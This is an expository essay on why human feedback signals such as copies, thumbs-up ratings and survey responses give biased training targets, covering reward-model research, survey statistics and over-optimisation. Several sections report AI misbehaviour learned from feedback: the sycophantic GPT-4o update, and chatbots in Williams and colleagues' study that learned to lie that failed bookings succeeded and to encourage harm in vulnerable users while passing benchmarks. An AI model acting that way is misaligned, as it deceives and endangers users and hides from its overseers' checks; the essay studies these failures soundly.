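Suppose someone asks how to fix an error message. One answer is a block of code, which satisfies 50% of users, and 80% of users are inclined to copy code. Another answer explains which setting to change. It satisfies 70% of users, but only 20% of users are inclined to copy an explanation. The copy rates are 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% for the code and 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% for the explanation, so a naive learner ranks the code higher no matter how many copies it records.

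Wang and colleagues illustrate the bias by noting that people often copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy anything from casual conversation. This difference alone may do little harm, because the reinforcement learning they use compares several answers to the same prompt. The chatbot learns the wrong preference when people are more inclined to copy one answer to a prompt than another, as with the code and the explanation.

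ImplicitRM divides users into four groups. The table shows these groups for the explanation, using ImplicitRM's assumption that satisfaction and the inclination to act are independent for any given prompt and answer.

| Group | Satisfied | Inclined to act | Copy recorded | Share of all users | Share of users who did not copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes | 14% | – |
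| Negative and active | No | Yes | No | 6% | 7% |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No | 56% | 65% |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No | 24% | 28% |

The method trains two small neural networks on top of a language model whose parameters stay fixed. One network predicts satisfaction and the other the inclination to act. At each step, the method uses their current predictions to calculate the chance that an uncopied answer belongs to each of the three possible groups. If the predictions for the explanation are 0.7 and 0.2, a missing copy counts as 65% satisfied and 35% dissatisfied. The method then updates both networks and repeats the calculation, much like the expectation-maximisation algorithm described earlier.

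Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting training objective is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct. But copies alone do not determine those probabilities, just as clicks at a single rank do not determine relevance. The two networks receive the same information and enter the formulas in the same way, so swapping the predictions of 0.7 and 0.2 would not change the fit.

A search engine can resolve this ambiguity by moving an item to another rank. A chatbot's answer has no rank, and a user's inclination to copy it may depend on the answer itself. This is close to the extreme case in Chen and colleagues' identifiability analysis, where every item has its own context. Similar answers do not help the way similar documents did, because satisfaction and the inclination to copy can both vary with the same features. The operator needs a further assumption or another source of data,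 such as a survey asking a random sample of users whether an answer helped them, though the people who reply may differ from those who don't.

### How well ImplicitRM worked

To test the method, Wang and colleagues needed to know which users were really satisfied. They took three public datasets of rated answers, split the ratings at the median, and treated the upper half as coming from satisfied users. They then simulated which of those users gave feedback, trained reward models on that feedback, and tested the models on the original ratings.

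The score is R-squared, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Doubly robust estimation | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
| SelectMix, a method for noisy labels | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.735 |
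| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

ImplicitRM had the highest R-squared on all three datasets. Plain propensity weighting scored lower than the naive learner on HelpSteer and only slightly higher on UltraFeedback. Wang and colleagues explain that most methods of this kind are designed for explicit ratings, so applying them here meant treating every response a user didn't copy as rejected. Weighting missing clicks caused a similar problem in the earlier study of email search.

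The simulation makes these differences hard to interpret. According to the paper's description, the chance that a simulated user acted depended on whether the user was satisfied, not on the type of question or answer. If all satisfied users are equally likely to copy, the naive learner underestimates every answer by the same factor but still ranks them correctly. R-squared penalises the underestimate, although only the ranking matters when a chatbot chooses between answers. The test therefore lacks the variation by type that made the naive learner prefer the code in the example above.

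The researchers also used several of the reward models to train chatbots, which should depend more on how a reward model ranks answers than on the level of its scores. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to refuse harmful requests. On HarmBench, a collection of such requests, another language model judged 93% of its responses safe when the reward model came from ImplicitRM, compared with 84% for the naive reward model. This suggests that the correction also improved how the reward model ranked answers.

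Wang and colleagues varied several conditions, but not the number of feedback records. As the share of satisfied users who acted rose from 10% to 90%, ImplicitRM's lead in R-squared on UltraFeedback fell from about 0.65 to 0.10. Larger language models also helped the naive learner, whose score on PKU-SafeRLHF rose from 0.479 with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 0.613 with a 32-billion-parameter one. But ImplicitRM scored 0.755 with the smaller model.

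Performance also improved with larger batches, up to a point, which the researchers interpret as a sign of consistency. But batch size is the number of examples the program processes before each update, not the total number it learns from. The experiments therefore show a bias at fixed amounts of simulated data. Theory predicts an error floor for the naive learner under these conditions, but the researchers did not measure a learning curve that would show it.

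### What users write back

People also react in words, by thanking the chatbot, correcting it or repeating their request more clearly. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines such replies in two public collections of real conversations. WildChat contains conversations from a free chatbot that people used for everyday tasks. LMSYS comes from a website where people compare and evaluate chatbots.

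The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Feedback was common, especially later in a conversation, but mostly negative. Praise was rare and not always a sign of a good answer. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, and some users praised chatbots for complying with inappropriate requests. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to get the chatbot to break its safety rules. A developer who treated all praise as a reward would train the chatbot to comply with such requests.

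To test whether the replies could improve a model, Liu and colleagues used about 20,000 conversations for each training set. In one version, they trained the model towards answers users had praised and away from answers users had criticised. In the others, they trained it to imitate new answers written by GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model. For some of these answers, they gave GPT-4o-mini the user's criticism of the original.

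The table gives the results for Vicuna-7B, a small open model, with training data from WildChat. MT-Bench consists of short questions written by researchers, and WildBench consists of longer, harder requests from real users. GPT-4 graded the answers on both tests.

| Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Original answers, marked as praised or criticised | 6.15 | 24.3 |
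| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that led to criticism, written without seeing it | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers to the same kind of requests, written after seeing the criticism | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using what people had written gave the best score on the short questions and the worst on the harder requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that these requests already state what the user wants, so a model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow the instructions less closely. Results also differed between models. Training on praise and criticism alone raised the MT-Bench score of another small model, Mistral-7B, from 3.09 to 5.08.

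Some of the weakness may come from how the researchers collected the feedback. They used GPT-4o-mini to find it. In a test on their labelled conversations, the model found only about 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Collecting more conversations would average out random mistakes, but not a tendency to miss particular kinds of complaint. The researchers did not compare different quantities of data, so their results don't show whether the gains had levelled off.

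### A dispute about the graders

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that users' replies are more useful than these results suggest. They think the language models that grade the answers often fail to detect the improvements.

Two models revised faulty answers, with and without feedback. Of these answers, 2,000 contained a deliberately inserted mistake, such as reversing cause and effect or deleting an essential condition from a database command. Another 1,000 came from real conversations in which a user had complained. A language model checked whether each revision fixed the problem. In a separate comparison, a language model judged which of the two revisions was better overall.

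The last column of the table covers only cases in which the revision made with feedback fixed the problem and the revision made without it did not. It gives the share of these cases in which the judge preferred the fixed answer. The remaining cases include ties.

| Faulty answers | Model revising them | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
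| Inserted mistakes | Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Inserted mistakes | Qwen3-8B | 49% | 81% | 81% |
| Real complaints | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Feedback helped in every case, but the model judging the revisions often failed to prefer the improved answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that judging was harder when the judge could not fix the mistake without help. When Gemini 3 Flash judged revisions by the smaller Qwen model, it chose the correct revision 88% of the time if it had been able to fix the same mistake unaided, and 72% of the time if it had needed feedback. They also found that revisions made without feedback changed style more often and content less often, and that the judge tended to favour changes in style.

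The evidence is strongest for the inserted mistakes, because the researchers knew what was wrong. Human checks agreed well with the automatic judgments of whether a revision had fixed them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). For real complaints, kappa was only 0.24, so the figures in the last two rows are much less certain. The checker was also given the user's complaint, so it may have credited a revision for responding to the complaint even when the new answer was no better.

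The study weakens the case against learning from what users write, because Liu and colleagues also used language models to grade answers. But biased grading does not explain the praise for answers that broke safety rules. Many complaints are also personal. Don-Yehiya and colleagues discarded about half the real complaints because they did not apply to other users asking the same question, as when a user asked for a recipe and only later said it should be vegan.

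They revised individual answers and did not train a model on the feedback, though they expect the benefit to carry over to training. Their results show that complaints contain useful information and that the graders can be biased against it, but not how performance changes as complaints accumulate. As with Baidu's expert ratings, a learning curve would be hard to interpret without a more reliable measure of improvement.

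### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even when many people give feedback, they may reward the wrong behaviour. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

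OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, 27 April, the company had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory and more recent data. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward in reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably made the sycophancy worse.

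To see how an extra reward can have this effect, suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-up ratings. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the totals are

candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The candid answer wins if w is below one third, and the flattering one wins if w is higher. More ratings would make the 0.5 and the 0.9 more accurate but would not change which answer wins at a given weight.

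OpenAI released the new model after its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable results. None of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The A/B tests measured thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and usage, so they could share a bias with the feedback used in training, just as held-out clicks can share a bias with the clicks used to train a ranker.

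OpenAI's shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also mentioned that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a lack of potential feedback is an unlikely explanation. But neither account describes a test that removed the thumbs signal but kept the other changes. The episode is good evidence that many favourable reactions can accompany worse behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the ratings caused the change, and it provides no learning curve that could show a plateau.

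### Why more ratings may not remove sycophancy

Researchers had already found a preference for agreement with users in the data used to train chatbots. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five adjusted their answers to what the user seemed to believe. When a user questioned an answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Meta's LLaMA 2.

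To look for a cause, the researchers analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the answer they thought was better. They used GPT-4 to describe each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and fitted a model that predicted people's choices from these features. Other things being equal, people were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs, and this feature was consistently among the most predictive. People also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points.

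Reward models trained on such choices can have the same preference. Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model used for Claude 2, which was trained on a mixture of human and AI judgments. They gave it 266 common misconceptions, each with a sycophantic answer and a truthful one. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer higher than a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

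Optimizing the chatbot's answers against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 gave increasingly biased feedback on users' arguments and repeated more of their mistakes. But when the researchers sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest score, the chosen answers repeated fewer mistakes. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training probably contributed.

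Sharma and colleagues then asked whether more human feedback could improve the reward model. They showed crowd workers a sycophantic answer and a truthful answer with an explanation, and collected five choices for each pair. The workers usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

Whether extra ratings help depends on which answer most raters prefer. The table gives the chance that the majority chooses the truthful answer, assuming that raters choose independently and each has the same chance of preferring it.

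| Chance that one rater prefers the truthful answer | Majority of 5 raters | Majority of 101 raters |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 98% |
| 45% | 41% | 16% |

As with clicks on A and B, more data help only if people already choose the better option more often than not. When most people find the falsehood more convincing, a developer needs raters who are better informed or who have more time and better tools.

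The crowd workers did not hold the misconceptions and could not look up the facts. A user who believes a falsehood may be more likely to reward agreement, but a user who knows the subject may also notice errors that a crowd worker would miss. The study shows a bias in the crowd workers' choices and in the reward model trained on them. It did not retrain that model on increasing numbers of choices, so it does not show a plateau.

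### Learning to influence the user

In the previous examples, people reward an answer for the wrong reason. A chatbot can also learn to change what people know or do so that they respond favourably. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with simulated users in four situations.

| Situation | Behaviour that earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
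|---|---|---|
| A user wants to do something harmful, such as using drugs again | Supporting the wish | To encourage the harmful behaviour |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking system returns an error | Not mentioning the error | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Advice that led the user to try it and enjoy it | To leave out the risks |
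| A user asks a political question | Agreeing with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already received safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, mostly played by another copy of the same model. The researchers then trained it on the conversations with especially positive or negative ratings and used the updated version in the next round. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 series, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned the harmful behaviour.

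At first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues then divided the users in the first situation into two groups. Vulnerable users rewarded encouragement to do something harmful, while the others rewarded sound advice. The chatbot received a short description of each user's character. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving appropriate advice to almost everyone else. This happened even when the description didn't say that these users were gullible, as long as something in it distinguished them.

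Even a small minority of users can matter. Suppose the vulnerable 2% approve only of harmful encouragement and the other 98% approve only of sound advice. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice gets approval from 98% of users, while one that tells the groups apart can get approval from all of them. The average rating rises by only two percentage points, so an operator who monitors the average could easily mistake the change for a small improvement. If only 0.2% were vulnerable, targeting them would still raise the average.

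Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither was reliable. They mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but the chatbot still learned much of the harmful behaviour. They also used a language model to filter out harmful conversations before training. This reduced the harm in some situations, but in the booking situation the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

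Standard tests also missed much of the problem. On published benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the differences in score disappeared. Adding safety examples improved some benchmark scores without removing the harmful behaviour.

This result goes beyond an error floor, because each update changed the conversations that produced the next ratings, and the behaviour got worse. The researchers trained each chatbot until its ratings stopped rising, so the plateau was in measured satisfaction rather than the quality of the answers. They did not separate the effect of more ratings from that of longer training. They also designed the simulated users to reward harmful behaviour, and they acknowledge that the third situation in the table was unrealistic. The experiment shows that a chatbot can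 learn to find and exploit such users through ordinary training, but it does not measure how common such users are.

### Love reactions in a live chatbot

A later paper, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), tested training on user reactions in a live chatbot and found a milder form of the problem. Users could leave a "Love" reaction on the chatbot's messages. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these reactions and combined its score with other rewards. They then randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the chatbot, trained with no, moderate or heavy weight on the predicted reactions. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

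The more weight the reactions had in training, the more of them the chatbot received. The researchers report that the change mainly affected its personality, but the version that gave reactions the most weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily. Perhaps users are more likely to leave a Love reaction on a warm farewell, in which case ending conversations brought in more reactions without improving the answers.

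The researchers assigned users at random, so the experiment gives stronger evidence of cause and effect than OpenAI's account of GPT-4o. It also shows that the harm depends on how much weight developers give the reactions. But the researchers varied that weight, not the number of reactions used to train the reward model, so the experiment demonstrates a bias but does not test whether adding reactions leads to a plateau. The early endings were not apparent from the count of Love reactions. The researchers found them by reading the chatbot's responses.

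## Does the limit apply to human signals in general?

Clicks, copies and thumbs-up ratings are all proxy signals, meaning observable human responses that stand in for the quantity someone wants to learn. Opinion polls and patients' ratings of clinics are proxy signals too. The argument about clicks applies to any such signal under three conditions:

1. The signal depends on something besides the target.
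2. This dependence differs systematically between the options that the learner compares.
3. With enough data, the learner converges to the signal.

The learner's estimates then settle at values that differ from the target, and more data of the same kind will not correct them. The difference does harm only if it is also large enough to change a decision.

Suppose patients rate two clinics on a ten-point scale. The care deserves a 7 at the first clinic and an 8 at the second, but patients also take off points for long waits.

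| Where patients wait | Points lost | First clinic's rating | Second clinic's rating | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 7 | 8 | Right |
| Both clinics | 2 | 5 | 6 | Right |
| Second clinic only | 0.5 | 7 | 7.5 | Right |
| Second clinic only | 2 | 7 | 6 | Wrong |

As with clicks, inaccurate ratings can still rank clinics in the right order. The ranking is wrong only when the better clinic's extra penalty is larger than its true lead. Whether the penalty counts as an error depends on what the ratings are meant to measure. A health service that wants to know how patients feel about the whole visit should leave the penalty in.

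### Two million voters worth four hundred

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, analysed the same problem in large surveys, where the learner is just an average. Let f be the fraction of the population that responds. Let G be 1 for a person who supports a given candidate and 0 for anyone else, and let R be 1 for a person who responds and 0 for anyone else. Then

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

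Here ρ is the correlation between R and G across the whole population, and σ is the standard deviation of G. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation.

The formula follows from writing the average among respondents as E[RG]/f, where E is the average over the population. Subtracting E[G] gives (E[RG] − f × E[G])/f, which is the covariance of R and G divided by f. The covariance equals ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ, and dividing by f gives the formula. The result is exact and holds regardless of why people respond, provided they answer truthfully.

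Meng applied it to the 2016 US presidential election. Suppose 1% of the roughly 231.6 million eligible voters respond, or about 2.3 million people, and half the electorate supports Donald Trump. If 0.95% of his supporters respond and 1.05% of everyone else, the correlation is about −0.005 and the poll puts his support at 47.5%. A random sample with the same expected squared error would contain

f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ² = (0.01/0.99) × 40,000 ≈ 404 people

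An analyst who treated the 2.3 million as a random sample would report a margin of error below a tenth of a percentage point, but the true value would be about 75 standard errors from the estimate.

The correlation of 0.005 is realistic, because Meng estimated it by comparing a large election survey with the votes later cast. He could not have estimated it from the survey alone, because everyone in the sample had responded. Pollsters try to correct for the correlation by weighting responses, as search engines do with clicks, but they seldom know anyone's chance of responding. Meng argues that weighting often reduces the error without bringing the correlation down to the level of a random sample.

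Whether a larger sample reduces the error depends on what stays fixed as it grows. Suppose everyone becomes fifty times as likely to respond, so that 47.5% of Trump's supporters and 52.5% of the others do. The poll now includes about 115 million people and still puts his support at 47.5%. The correlation has strengthened to −0.05, and the effective sample size is again 400. If the correlation had stayed at −0.005, the error would have fallen from 2.5 percentage points to 0.25. A survey therefore has an error floor as long as the ratio between the groups' response rates stays the same. That ratio has to change once enough people respond, and the error disappears if everyone does. Clicks have no such endpoint, because a user can open the results page and still not look at an item.

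The bias may also persist from one election to the next. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) repeated the analysis on a 2024 survey of 60,000 Americans, before the final weighting. After adjusting for turnout, the correlation for Trump voters was −0.0030, compared with −0.0045 in 2016. Using all respondents, the 4,222 people in Texas were about as informative as 19 randomly chosen people, and the 88 in Wyoming were about as informative as 17. Correcting the 2024 survey with the 2016 correlation reduced the typical error in Trump's state vote shares from 13 percentage points to 5. The correction worked because the bias had changed little, and Chooi cautions that it may shift in future elections.

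Surveys of Covid-19 vaccination had similar problems. According to *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021), a Facebook survey with about 250,000 responses a week and a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 both overestimated how many Americans had received a first dose. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys in India, one with a median of 25,000 responses and one with 2,700. The larger survey was off by 37 percentage points on average and the smaller by 14.

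*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the American analysis, objects that the data defect correlation leaves out sources of error other than sampling. It also argues that the correlation does not show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. If a survey overestimates vaccination by ten points every month, the change from one month to the next is still right, because both months have the same error. But if the kind of people who respond changes over time, the trend is wrong too.

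### Combining several signals

An operator can combine signals, hoping their errors cancel. If sixteen signals have independent errors that average zero and are typically 2 points in size, their average has a typical error of 2/√16 = 0.5 points. But if all sixteen also share a 1-point error in the same direction, that error remains however many more such signals the operator adds.

Errors from different sources are often in the same direction. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with a benchmark for vaccination among adults under 60. Of the 29 that differed significantly, 24 overestimated vaccination and five underestimated it, so an average of all the surveys would probably still be too high.

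The same risk applies to chatbots. A developer might combine thumbs-up ratings, return visits and preferences between answers, but flattery could raise all three, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests. Combining signals helps more when they have different weaknesses. For example, people copy code more readily than explanations, but may spend longer reading the explanations. Even then, the errors cancel only if they are similar in size, and checking that requires some knowledge of the target.

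### Models that outperform their supervisors

A learner that already knows something about the task may not converge to the signal. Researchers at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). They trained a small language model on correct answers, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers. If the small model scores 60% and the large model scores 80% when trained on correct answers, a large model that scores 70% when trained on the small model's labels has recovered half the gap.

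The students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of it with the weakest supervisors and more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, the task a reward model is trained for, students usually recovered only about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

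Performance on the language tasks improved a great deal with an added training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this term raised the typical share from about 25% to nearly 80%. But none of the methods worked in every setting.

These results do not show that more labels would remove the remaining error. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, plain training should make the student imitate the supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap. They saw signs of this in practice. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell well before the end of its first pass through the training data. The decline came from learning the supervisor's mistakes rather than memorising repeated examples, since every label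 was still new to the student. On the preference task, stopping at the best moment would have recovered about five percentage points more of the gap, but finding that moment required the correct answers.

Smaller experiments in the same paper suggest that students improve more on their supervisor when the mistakes in its labels are hard to imitate. A human preference for agreeable answers may be easy to imitate, especially for a model trained on large amounts of human writing. The researchers expect future models to be good at imitating people, which could make these results too optimistic. Their language models had also read human text that showed how to do many of the tasks. An image-recognition test avoided this second problem. A supervisor with 56.6% accuracy trained a student that reached 64.2%. The student's ceiling was 74.9%, so it recovered about 42% of the gap.

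*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later supported these limits with theory, attributing them mainly to the weak model and the training objective. It warned against training the strong model on the weak model's labels for too long. It also proved that, under certain assumptions, the strong model improves on the weak one by at least as much as the two models disagree.

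The two clinics show how prior knowledge can produce such an improvement. The clinics' true scores are 7 and 8, but patients' ratings settle at 7 and 6. If the learner knows that the true scores add up to 15 and chooses the pair with that sum closest to the ratings, it gets 8 and 7. The total squared error falls from 4 to 2, and this improvement of 2 equals the squared disagreement between the learner's scores and the ratings. The learner never converges to the ratings, no matter how many it receives, but it still ranks the worse clinic first.

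### A small clean sample

An operator who can measure the target in a few cases can use them to correct a large biased sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for this. It was designed for predictions from a machine-learning model, but patients' ratings can play the same role. The estimate is

average prediction in the large sample + average of (true value − prediction) in the small sample

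Suppose 100,000 patients give the second clinic an average rating of 6.0. Inspectors then assess 200 randomly chosen visits and rate the care 7.9 on average, while the patients' ratings of those same visits average 5.9. The correction is 2.0, which raises the estimate from 6.0 to 8.0.

Combining the patients' ratings with the inspections gives a more precise estimate than the inspectors' own average of 7.9. If the quality of care varies between visits with a standard deviation of 1.5, the inspectors' average has a standard error of 1.5/√200 = 0.11. If the difference between the inspectors' scores and the patients' has a standard deviation of only 1.0, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.07. Inspections alone would need about 450 visits to match that. Another million ratings would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 200 inspections.

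*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the method gives valid results however poor the predictions are. Poor predictions just don't make the estimate more precise. *PPI++* (2023), a later version of the method, automatically chooses how much weight to give the predictions, from none to full, and is essentially never worse than either ignoring them or using the original method.

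All of this requires a clean sample that represents the same population as the large one. Inspectors who visited only on quiet days would measure the wrong correction. In the Baidu data, experts rated many documents that users never saw on the first page, so their ratings could not serve as a clean sample for the clicks without further adjustment. The clean labels must also measure the target itself. If inspectors dislike long waits too, their scores carry part of the same bias.

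The labels used to measure a model's prediction error should not also have been used to train it. A model usually fits its training examples better than new ones, which makes the errors look too small and the confidence intervals too narrow. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2023) offer a way to use one small labelled set for both purposes, and report that it works better than setting some of the labels aside for training. The operator also needs enough labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that researchers who count predictions as true labels plan studies that are too small.

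Non-response can bias a small sample too. Meng compares a survey that contacts 1% of the population and gets replies from 60% of those contacted with an administrative dataset that covers 80% of the population. The dataset is better if its data defect correlation is less than about 26 times the survey's. If it covered only half the population, the threshold would be about 13 times. A satisfaction survey that few chatbot users answer may therefore be a poor replacement for millions of reactions.

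A clean sample also directly corrects the error only for the items sampled. The 200 inspections at the second clinic give no information about the first, and the operator needs a correction for both to compare them. With millions of web pages or chatbot answers, the operator has to assume that the error follows a pattern that carries over from the sampled items to the rest.

### Separating preferences from mistakes

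Inspectors can measure the target directly for a clinic, at least in principle, but it is less clear how anyone could do this for human preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it.

An explanation of a person's behaviour can be divided into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. An observer sees only the actions. If a chess player gives away her queen and loses, at least four explanations fit what the observer saw.

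| What she wants | How she chooses moves |
|---|---|
| To win | Reasonably well, with some mistakes |
| To play exactly the moves she played | Perfectly |
| To avoid exactly the moves she played | As badly as possible |
| Nothing | By fixed habit |

With the details filled in, all four predict the same moves in every position, including those she has not yet faced, so watching more games cannot tell them apart.

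Choosing the simplest explanation, as Occam's razor recommends, would probably favour the one in which she plays perfectly over the ordinary one, in which she makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the wants and the planner. Any pair that explains the behaviour can also generate it, so its description cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The explanation in which she plays perfectly needs only that description and a short instruction to want whatever it produces, so it is almost as simple as any explanation can be. The ordinary explanation is probably longer because it must also specify which moves were mistakes.

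This resembles the click log in which an item's relevance could be 0.4 or 0.5, depending on how often users looked at it. Swapping items between ranks resolved that ambiguity, but only if we assume people want an item equally wherever it appears. Someone who rejected this assumption could claim that users want whatever is on top. Swaps would confirm that users click the top item more often, but could not show that the extra clicks are a mistake.

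The main reply is that nobody has to infer preferences without assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as a preference or a mistake, and that behaviour alone cannot provide them. Many of these assumptions are hard to dispute, such as that chess players usually want to win. An observer who knows what people want in some situations can study their mistakes there and look for the same ones elsewhere, though this assumes that people make the same mistakes in both.

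Another reply is to ask people what they want. The player will probably say she did not mean to lose her queen. But her answer is also behaviour, and the observer must assume it is honest and that she understands her own motives. These assumptions are often reasonable, but less so for a person who enjoys flattery and does not realise that it affected their rating.

A third reply is that simplicity could be measured differently. The proof shows that the strange explanations are about as short as possible, but one could penalise them in other ways, for example by ruling out wants that merely copy the behaviour, which would exclude the perfect player. But the choice of penalty is again an assumption that we cannot test by observing the behaviour.

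The argument gives a strong reason not to expect that collecting more behavioural data will eventually reveal people's preferences. It is a much weaker objection to a specific correction based on a plausible assumption. For example, a search engine's designers can adjust for how rarely users see second-page results, even if they have no complete theory of what people want.

### Over-optimisation

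So far, the learner has only made estimates. Training a chatbot to score highly on a learned reward can cause a separate problem called over-optimisation, in which raising the score eventually makes the answers worse.

Suppose one answer in a thousand is confident, detailed and wrong, and the reward model scores such answers above all correct ones. The simplest way to optimise against this reward is best-of-n sampling, in which the system generates n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

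| Answers generated | Chance that the system gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% |

The reward model is the same in every row, but its mistake hardly matters when the system gives the first answer it generates and almost always matters when the system searches through ten thousand answers.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect. Measuring it with people would have required too many ratings, so they treated one reward model as the truth and called it the gold model. They used its preferences to train other reward models, called proxies. They then optimised answers against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement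 learning, it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised chatbot and the original, so it measures how far training has changed the chatbot's answers. The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and how much data it was trained on. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gold score peaks at about 1.36 when d is 2.7, falls back to its starting value when d is 7.4, and keeps falling beyond that.

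Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in methods that train a chatbot directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. They measured quality by GPT-4's judgments. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

Unlike an error floor, over-optimisation can shrink with more of the same data. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model that scored the answers also produced the labels, so the labels contained no systematic bias. The proxies were wrong because they had learned from limited data.

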